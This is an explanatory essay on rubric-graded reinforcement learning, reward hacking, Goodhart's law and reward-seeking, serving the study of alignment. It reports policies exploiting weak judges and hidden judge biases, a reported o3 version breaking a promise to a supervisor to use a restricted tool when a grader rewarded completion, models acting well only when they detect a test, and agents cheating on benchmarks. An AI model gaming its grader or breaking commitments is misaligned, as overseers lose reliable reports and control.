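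Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the policy had just started getting credit for. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's apparent new successes were not successes according to the panel. The policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the policy kept most of its gain. Policies two and four times as large showed the same rise in exploitation under the weak judge.

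The rise in the rate under the weak judge is better evidence than the rates themselves. An erratic judge changes some verdicts by chance, so some of the new credit would be undeserved even if the policy learned nothing. The panel can also be wrong. On a 100-point measure of agreement with medical and science experts, the strong judge and the panel's members scored about 80, while the weak judge scored about 75. The panel may therefore have rejected some deserved credit in the strong judge's runs. But neither problem readily explains why the rate kept rising under the weak judge when the judge and the panel stayed the same.

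Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain what went wrong in each of 53,447 cases and sorted the explanations into three kinds. One of their criteria shows the differences. The answer must state that in pregnancy the volume of blood plasma grows more than the mass of red cells, which dilutes the blood. These invented answers would each fail it:

- *Partial* (36% of cases). The answer compares plasma with red cells but doesn't mention dilution, and the judge accepts one part as the whole.
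- *Implicit* (35%). The answer mentions that pregnant women's blood tests often show a lower concentration of red cells, and the judge fills in the reason.
- *Imprecise* (29%). The answer states that the amount of blood increases in pregnancy, and the judge accepts this because it is on the right topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. The most common kind was returning "true" for an answer that met only part of a criterion, even though the weak judge's instructions explicitly required an answer to meet every part. Adding instructions about how to apply a rubric has limited value, because the judge can misapply those too.

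Having three large models grade every answer is expensive, so the researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They give the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable the policy makes those same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, close to the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Developers could use this to decide when to stop training.

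In the same experiment, the rubric raised scores more as an instruction than as a grading standard. Before training, the panel gave the policy's medical answers 0.25 when the policy couldn't see the rubric and 0.75 when it could. During training with the weak judge, the score without the rubric never rose above 0.38. Seeing the rubric helps partly because many criteria contain facts that the answer should include, but users don't send a rubric with their questions.

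### Missing criteria

The other failure appears in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel of three models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. Because the same panel gave both verdicts, a better judge would not have solved the problem.

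Without the rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long (5,778 characters on average, compared with 2,086) and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors and other faults had 8.6%. A rubric writer can easily list facts that an answer about headaches should mention, but not every false claim it might add. During training, the share of criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6%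 to 42.5% in the first group and fell slightly in the second.

This explanation is plausible, though the researchers did not test it by changing the weights. A comparison with HealthBench supports it. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, and on its questions the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the original's. But its questions also differ in other ways, and the model had not trained on its rubrics.

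The verdicts without rubrics also depended on written criteria. The instructions defined the five qualities in the table and told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness. A long list with several errors was to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's short answers. The experiment therefore compares two written standards rather than a written standard with quality itself. The increase in false claims is the strongest reason to trust the judges' instructions over the rubrics here, since hardly anyone who asks for medical advice wants more false claims.

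A judge can also reward something that nobody wrote down. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known preference by adding half a point to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus, and the total score rose while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model that learned to praise itself on medical questions fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on HealthBench, whereas training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. Policies learned to earn the bonus sooner if the feature already tended to occur in good answers. Real judges' preferences are probably harder to detect, because several can operate at once and nobody knows in advance what they are.

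### Two attempts to repair rubrics

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Many rubrics contain the same general criteria, such as "well-organized", and a policy can satisfy them by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. If such a criterion is sometimes absent, that opening raises the reward less reliably. The method grades all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable.

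The researchers trained three Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on separate questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In science, leaving out about half the criteria raised the largest model's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. In medicine, the gains were at most 3 points.

Dropout helped mainly by slowing the decline after the peak. Without it, the largest model's science score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points. With it, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. Dropout is therefore useful mainly when developers can't tell where the peak is, since stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a better model than training for too long with it.

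Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore left out similar criteria together, which improved the results in both subjects and at every model size.

Dropout can't help when a rubric is missing a criterion. For example, no subset of the headache rubric's criteria penalises the claim about coffee. The tests might not reveal such a fault, since the stronger judge also graded by rubric.

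RubricArmor is an attempt to find missing criteria before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a loop of attack and repair:

1. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that should still get full marks.
2. The judge checks that the answer does get full marks, and another model checks that it really has a serious fault.
3. A third model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work.

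The loop runs for up to seven rounds. In the paper's example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the loop adds a check on the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best existing method. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing bad answers, accuracy fell to 71.7%. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence that the method reduces exploitation, which seems right, since they did not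 measure it directly.

The loop finds only the faults that its models propose and recognise. An answer could place Paris in Africa or get its population wrong, and no finite list covers every possible error. The model that confirms the faults also has to identify bad answers without help from the rubric. RubricArmor thus turns some of that model's judgement into criteria that people can read and correct. This is valuable, but the rubric won't cover faults that the model misses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's errors can end up in the revised rubric.

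### Judging what nobody has defined

Medical rubrics can at least list facts, but there is no such list for a good research proposal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, but agreement reached 68% among judgements made with strong confidence after discussion. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals from this group whose scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers' scores matched the preferred choice 77% of the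 time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so these results can't be used to rank the models reliably. They do show that progress on other benchmarks had not carried over to this one.

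One of the errors had a clear cause. The researchers and the models had the same rubric, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. But Baig and colleagues found that when both proposals answered the same question, that question drove 42% of the models' explanations. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question, worse than chance. When the researchers removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. As with GPT-4o-mini and the partial answers, a clear instruction had too little effect on the judge.

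Commenters on the *TASTE* post objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, by one estimate, and that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The models also judged alone, whereas the researchers could discuss the proposals. These are fair objections to treating 60% as a limit on what models can do. Also, nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been correct about which project would work.

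Research judgement looks quite different when it is defined by a measurement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines skill at designing experiments as efficiency, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computation has twice the skill. On eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. But TasteVal gives the model a problem and a way of scoring solutions. It doesn't measure skill at deciding which problem is worth working on, which is a large part of judging a proposal, so the two results are compatible.

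### A text for the whole model

A rubric covers one prompt, but AI companies also write documents meant to guide a model in every conversation. The constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 relies mainly on Claude's judgement. It contains a few absolute rules, called hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons. For almost everything else, Anthropic describes what it wants Claude to care about and explains why.

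Anthropic's main worry about rules is how a model might generalise from them. In its example, a model that learns to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might generalise to putting its own protection ahead of helping people. Anthropic does accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify.

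OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, has more explicit rules, especially about whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users can change. Short example conversations, with good and bad answers, show how the principles apply. But the Model Spec leaves a lot to judgement, because the model is expected to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

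Both companies use language models to apply such texts in training. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write example conversations and to rank possible answers. OpenAI has described a method, deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of the company's safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. A judge model with access to the rules then grades the answers. In each case, the text affects the final model only through another model's interpretation of it.

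*Stress-Testing Model Specs* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examined how much models differ in interpreting written criteria. The researchers gave twelve models from four companies requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and found more than 70,000 cases in which the answers differed significantly. The disagreements often occurred where a company's text contradicted itself or was ambiguous. Three models that judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers were looking for hard cases, so agreement on everyday requests is probably much higher, but when the text doesn't settle a hard case, the result depends on which model interprets it.

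### Why leave the criterion in words?

The best argument for writing criteria in words is that a reader can adapt them to the context, so the writer doesn't have to list every context in advance. "Advise seeing a doctor" is good guidance when most people ask about a headache, but useless when a neurologist asks about a patient. A competent reader sees the difference, whereas a formal rule would need separate exceptions for neurologists, nurses, and so on.

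Criteria written in words are also easy to revise. Someone who notices the claim about coffee can add "makes no false medical claims" to the rubric in a minute. To correct a reward model, developers would have to collect new comparisons and retrain it, without knowing exactly what else would change. People who know the goal but can't program can also help validate the rubric, because they can read it.

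The meaning of written criteria arguably depends on the model that applies them. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B used the same rubrics and grading instructions, but they rewarded different answers and produced different policies. A developer who replaces one with the other therefore changes the criterion, even if the text stays the same. The same happens with a constitution when a new model starts ranking the answers.

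Developers could keep the criterion's meaning fixed by never changing the judge model, its instructions or its settings. The text and the judge together would then assign a definite score to every answer, much as a reward model does. But this would also preserve the judge's mistakes, and most of the criterion would again consist of weights that nobody can read. Someone who approved the headache rubric after reading its four lines would have approved only part of what the policy learns from, because the policy would also learn from the judge's mistakes, such as counting two warning signs as three.

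## Why can a criterion that works as a test fail as a training target?

A judge model may agree with experts about nearly every answer in a sample and still be a poor guide for training. The sample comes from an existing policy, whereas training pushes the policy toward whatever answers the judge scores highest, including ones it overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

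### Picking the highest score

Suppose each case has a proxy score P = V + E, where V is its true value and E is an independent error. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Because V and E have the same distribution, on average they contribute equally to any given score. The expected true value of a case is therefore half its score, so a case that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3.

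Selecting by score still works here. The highest-scoring of 100,000 cases scores about 6.2 and has a true value of about 3.1, and searching more cases would find one with a higher true value.

Now suppose the error has the same mean and variance but heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common. For example, the density 2 / (π(1 + e²)²) falls only as 1/e⁴ for large e. With this density, an error of 10 is so much more common than a true value of 10 that a score of 10 almost certainly comes from a large error. For a high score p, an error of p − v is about 1 + 4v/p times as likely as an error of p. Weighting each true value v by this factor gives an expected true value of about 4/p, which shrinks as the score grows.

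| | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with true value, over all cases | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Typical highest score among 100,000 cases | 6.2 | about 30 |
| Average true value of the highest-scoring case | 3.1 | about 0.1 |

A developer who judged the two proxies by their correlation with the truth would rate them equally good, but the second yields almost no gain when used as a target. Moderate selection does help even with the heavy-tailed error. The expected true value rises to about 1.5 for cases that score around 3, then starts to fall.

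### A higher score for a worse policy

Training changes a policy instead of picking from a fixed list. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is a policy's value by the proxy and J₂ its value by the true reward.

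In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room. It ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one.

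That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the attic and the kitchen, which has a proxy value of 1 and a true value to the owner of 2. If it then stops cleaning the kitchen and starts cleaning the bedroom one time in ten, the proxy value rises to 1.1 and the true value falls to 1.1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose their actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value). The proof is short if the robot may toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one policy or another for the whole run:

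1. Suppose the rewards never conflict. Then some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. Mixing these two with a coin gives every value in between.
2. Take any other policy. By the proxy it is exactly as good as some mixture, say the one that uses the best policy 40% of the time. By the true reward it also equals some mixture, say the 60% one.
3. The 50% mixture is then better than this policy by the proxy and worse by the true reward, which is a conflict. To avoid one, the policy must equal the same mixture by both rewards.
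4. This holds for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The theorem also covers policies that can't remember the result of a coin toss, though the proof is harder. It still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy are considered, or only policies that act almost without randomness. It does not hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for such a list, any true reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently, for instance by treating two of them as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. With only two policies of unequal value, for example, a non-trivial proxy ranks them either as the true reward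 does or in reverse.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they conflict only over a policy that training would never find. For example, a proxy for clean dishes would rank a dishwashing robot too low if it solved climate change but left the dishes dirty, but this error does not matter in practice. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so it is common but not inevitable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes one based on correlation, under which optimising a proxy counts as hacking only if the proxy tracks the true reward for an initial policy.

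These objections do not undermine the practical recommendation of Skalse and colleagues, which is to use a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting and then validate the policy itself before deployment. On this view, a reward function is a training tool, and something else has to serve as the specification.

### Leaving something out

The theorem shows that some harmful change exists, but not how harmful it is. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how large the loss can be. In its model, several attributes of the world matter to a person and compete for limited resources, but the objective counts only some of them. If each attribute adds less benefit as it increases, and each further increase takes more away from the others, optimising the incomplete objective can make the person's total utility arbitrarily low. The paper compares such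 objectives to contracts, which also can't cover every eventuality.

For example, suppose utility is ln x + ln y, subject to x² + y² = 100, but the objective counts only x.

| x | y | Objective, ln x | True utility, ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 1.96 | 3.91 |
| 9.9 | 1.41 | 2.29 | 2.64 |
| 9.999 | 0.141 | 2.3025 | 0.35 |
| 9.99999 | 0.0141 | 2.3026 | −1.96 |

The last step raises the objective by less than 0.0002 and lowers utility by more than two points. Stopping at 9.9 would have achieved nearly all of the available gain in x and kept two thirds of the best possible utility.

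The assumptions matter because the loss would be limited if y couldn't fall below 1, and ignoring y would do no harm if x and y didn't compete. But the assumptions often hold, at least roughly. In the medical rubric experiment, for instance, the answers became more complete but less accurate and concise, and the rubrics gave little weight to accuracy and concision.

### The curve that rises and falls

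Gao and colleagues measured the effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

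R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20, and by 150 it is back where it started. The curve was similar for best-of-n sampling, which trains nothing and simply generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. So the decline doesn't depend on some peculiarity of reinforcement learning.

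Overoptimization also does not require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape of the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect.

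*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours training will amplify. A behaviour's advantage is how far answers containing it score above their group's average, divided by the spread of scores. In each batch of training, the logarithm of the behaviour's weight grows in proportion to this advantage. If the growth were 0.1 per batch, a behaviour found in 1% of answers would reach about 60% after 50 batches. The report fits the equation's one unknown constant on a single run. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains for each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

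### Traits that nobody rewarded

By the same arithmetic, training can change behaviour that the reward function does not measure. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct, and only correctness earns reward. If 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones sound confident, then half of all answers sound confident at first. Training that eliminates the incorrect answers raises this share to 60%.

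*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that training can affect a trait the reward does not measure. The reward depends on the quality of an action, and the trait is correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed at the start could not spread or decline. The changes matched the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection for one trait also changes traits correlated with it.

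In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues presented a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, a question researchers had mostly debated without numbers. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments. If a developer divides 1,000 updates among 100 environments, about ten updates reinforce a trick that works in only one of them, while all 1,000 can reinforce a strategy that works everywhere.

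A model can do well in every training environment by finding out what the evaluator rewards and doing that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which this strategy dominates if the environments are varied enough, even if it is very unlikely at first. Developers usually vary the environments to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks, but the added variety may also favor this strategy.

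### Aiming at the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this strategy reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader in some way and adapts its behaviour to what it expects the grader to reward. Reward hacking doesn't require this, since a model may skip difficult tests from learned habit without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may also behave perfectly if it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

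To measure reward-seeking, the researchers had to separate what the grader wants from what everyone else wants. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and reports. One copy's documents described graders that reward feature f and developers who prefer its opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed the two. The grader gap is

(rate of f when the grader rewards f) − (rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite).

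The gap is negative for a model that follows its developers and positive for one that follows its grader. Using two copies cancels out any general tendency to favour f. The researchers put the information in training documents because a capable model might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the work without the tool.

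| How often the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The later versions also sided more with the grader on neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact expression, while comparisons between other authorities changed little. Reward hacking seems to encourage the tendency. In an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the gap was 86 points, up from 33 in the original model. To check the method, the researchers trained models to flatter one particular authority, and on short programming tasks the measurement identified that authority each time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes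 this check and also shows a late version of o3 answering a request for a random odd number with 4, because a stray block of data contained a reference to a grader that rewards even numbers.

In the promise experiment, the late version already broke its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as it did in the 87% condition. The documents about task completion therefore didn't make it less honest, but the documents about a grader that favors honesty made it much more honest. This still shows that its honesty depended on the grader.

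It is unclear how general the result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The models and their training differ, so both results may be right, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. At Anthropic, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly flawed environments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot in ordinary conversation, though it complied when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible.

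A better-worded criterion doesn't obviously prevent this failure. Suppose a company writes a perfect definition of honest work and a perfect grader applies it. A model that aims at honest work for its own sake and a model that aims to satisfy the grader would both do honest work in training and get the same reward, so training wouldn't favour either. They would behave differently only where there was no grader, or where a grader rewarded something else. The wording still matters, because the model that aims to satisfy the grader scores higher whenever the grader rewards something unintended. A better criterion removes that advantage without favouring the intended motive.

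### Stopping early

One response to Goodhart's law is to use criteria that a system can fully satisfy. If any score of at least 3 is enough, the system need not search for a score of 30. In the heavy-tailed example, about 1,600 of the 100,000 cases score at least 3, and one picked from them at random has an average true value of 1.3, compared with 0.1 for the top-scoring case. Choosing the threshold is difficult, because finding the best one requires measurements of true value. A threshold also doesn't help if the criterion is too permissive at every level, as with the single test that is fully satisfied by a program that always prints [1,3,4].

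Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies a related idea to the system's motives. If a model has a preference that takes few resources to satisfy, such as one for high reward, developers could satisfy it unless they notice the model acting dangerously. The model would then have less to gain from seizing control of its reward. This works only for preferences that are easy to satisfy, and the model could still deceive the developers about whether it is acting dangerously.

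Developers can also limit optimisation directly, by ending training early or penalising KL divergence from the starting policy. This helps because, in Gao and colleagues' curves, most of the gain comes before the peak. The KL penalty is weaker protection if a few answers get enormous undeserved scores. For example, if one answer in a million wrongly scores 1,000, raising its probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average reward, nearly all of them undeserved, while the policy hardly changes (the KL divergence is only about 0.08).

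### Checking and repairing

An evaluator not used in training can reveal when the proxy diverges from the goal, as the independent panel did in the rubric experiments. It loses some of this value each time developers use it to choose between models, because that is also selection, though much weaker than training. It can also share the training evaluator's blind spots, and a reward-seeking model may behave well for any evaluator it recognises. In Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user for that reason.

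This makes good results harder to interpret. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which records how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while several models from other companies exceeded 10%. The low rates are good news and show that reward hacking isn't an unavoidable result of training. But the benchmark measures behaviour, so it doesn't establish whether a model avoids cheating as an end in itself or because it expects someone to check.

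The remaining option is to correct the criterion during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that letting the person update the objective can prevent the collapse in their model. In the example above, someone who saw y falling could add it to the objective before x reached 9.999. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, a reward function repaired with human feedback and the true reward are unhackable relative to two policies: a reference policy and the policy that is best by the repaired reward. This guarantee is much weaker than agreement over all policies, but it covers the comparison a developer most needs, between the policy that training aims for and a known alternative.

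Corrections to a criterion work best when the 
criterion itself is at fault. If a model pursues whatever the grader rewards, penalising a newly discovered trick may only teach it that this grader now checks for that trick. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing for reward-seeking at intervals during training, when developers can still compare earlier and later versions to look for what changed.

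## Why do some evaluative concepts resist formal definition?

To correct a criterion, someone has to see where it goes wrong and what should replace it. For "remove duplicates", switching from one reading to the other took a single changed symbol. Nobody can do this for "cruel", "fair" or "a good answer", although people use these words every day and agree about most cases. Writers on the subject often run together four explanations:

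- *Vagueness.* The concept has borderline cases.
- *Open texture.* Cases can arise that nothing in the concept's past use settles.
- *Contestedness.* People who share the concept dispute its proper use.
- *Shapelessness.* No description in non-evaluative terms picks out the same cases.

A concept can have one of these features without having all of them, and some features cause much more trouble for a formal criterion than others.

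### Borderline cases

One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. By repeating that step, one can conclude that ten thousand grains are not a heap either. Philosophers disagree about where this argument goes wrong. Some think a heap begins at an exact number of grains, which nobody can know, while others think the word has no sharp boundary.

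A formal criterion needs a boundary, but people can agree on one. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives the example of agreeing to call a man "tall" if he measures at least 1.835 metres. The figure is arbitrary, but it does little harm because it could misclassify only men whom people would hesitate to classify anyway.

Training can make an arbitrary boundary matter more by making borderline cases common. If a filter blocks messages that score above 0.7 for abusiveness, and a policy earns reward for provocative messages that get through, the policy will learn to write messages that score just under 0.7. Even so, when a concept is vague, people at least know that they have to decide where to put the line.

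### Cases nobody thought of

A different problem is open texture, which the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described in 1945. Suppose an animal that looks, feels and purrs like a cat grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People had no trouble using the word "cat" before this happened, but their past use of it doesn't settle whether the animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Waismann thought that most concepts about the observable world have open texture. A sharper definition doesn't remove it, because nobody knows in advance what the next doubtful case will be.

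Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, calls Waismann's examples extravagant, but ordinary ones exist. People could once assume that the woman who gave birth to a child had also produced the egg. Once technology separated the two roles, it was no longer clear which woman "mother" meant. Shapiro and Roberts, who take this example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, note that people can respond by coining new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

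The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used open texture to explain why judges sometimes have to make law. A council's ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but the wording doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that people who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and that their aim is therefore partly undecided. The council wanted peace and quiet but never weighed that against children's enjoyment of toy cars. Until someone does, the rule is neither too strict nor too permissive about toy cars, because there is no intended goal on this point to compare it with. So nobody can finish validating such a rule in advance, however carefully they question the council.

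Scientific terms may be an exception. Many philosophers hold that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples people call gold, so chemists can settle new cases by investigation. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they note that classification depends on its purpose, as when cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges. In any case, scientific investigation could not settle the council's question of whether a toy car is a vehicle.

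### Disputes about proper use

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1955) argued that endless dispute is normal for an important group of concepts. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) summarises the conditions for belonging to this group. The concept must matter to people, be complex enough for them to weight its parts differently, and stay open to revision. The parties must also know that they disagree, and each must claim that its own version is the one faithful to the same original example.

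Democracy was one of Gallie's examples. It can mean that citizens are able to vote a government out, that anyone can rise to high office, or that people take an active part in running things. Suppose one country has free national elections but hardly any local participation, while in another, people run their towns through lively assemblies but rarely manage to replace the national government. More facts about the two countries won't settle which is more democratic, and neither will a sharper boundary around the concept, because people disagree about which part of democracy matters most.

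Gallie uses the shared original to answer the objection that the two sides simply mean different things by the same word. If both sides are trying to carry on the same tradition, they have something to disagree about. One can still doubt whether a shared original is enough to make it a single concept, but the practical problem is the same either way.

A formal definition can end a dispute over what an evaluative word means only by taking a side, and people who use the word competently will then find the definition too permissive or too strict. That may be acceptable when a definition is needed anyway. Bowker writes about medical education, where an accreditation body has to define "competence" whether or not doctors agree. Its definition can be sensible as long as people treat it as a decision and not as a finding about what competence is. Training a reward model to fit a single set of scores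 to raters who disagree also takes a side, but less openly.

### Describing and evaluating at once

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams discussed "thick" concepts, such as courage and brutality, which describe an act and evaluate it at once. Philosophers call "good" and "wrong" thin because they convey hardly anything about an act except the evaluation. "Cruel" is thick, and simple attempts to define it in non-evaluative terms fail in both directions:

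| Attempted definition | Wrongly includes | Wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| An act that causes pain | a dentist drilling a tooth | mocking someone who doesn't notice |
| An act intended to cause pain | a hard punch in a fair boxing match | leaving a dog in a hot car because going back is a nuisance |

Adding "without a good enough reason" deals with the dentist and the boxer, but "good enough" is itself an evaluation. Two failed attempts don't prove much, and a longer definition might do better. But according to the shapelessness thesis, no definition in non-evaluative terms could succeed, because actual and possible cruel acts share no non-evaluative feature that sets them apart from other acts.

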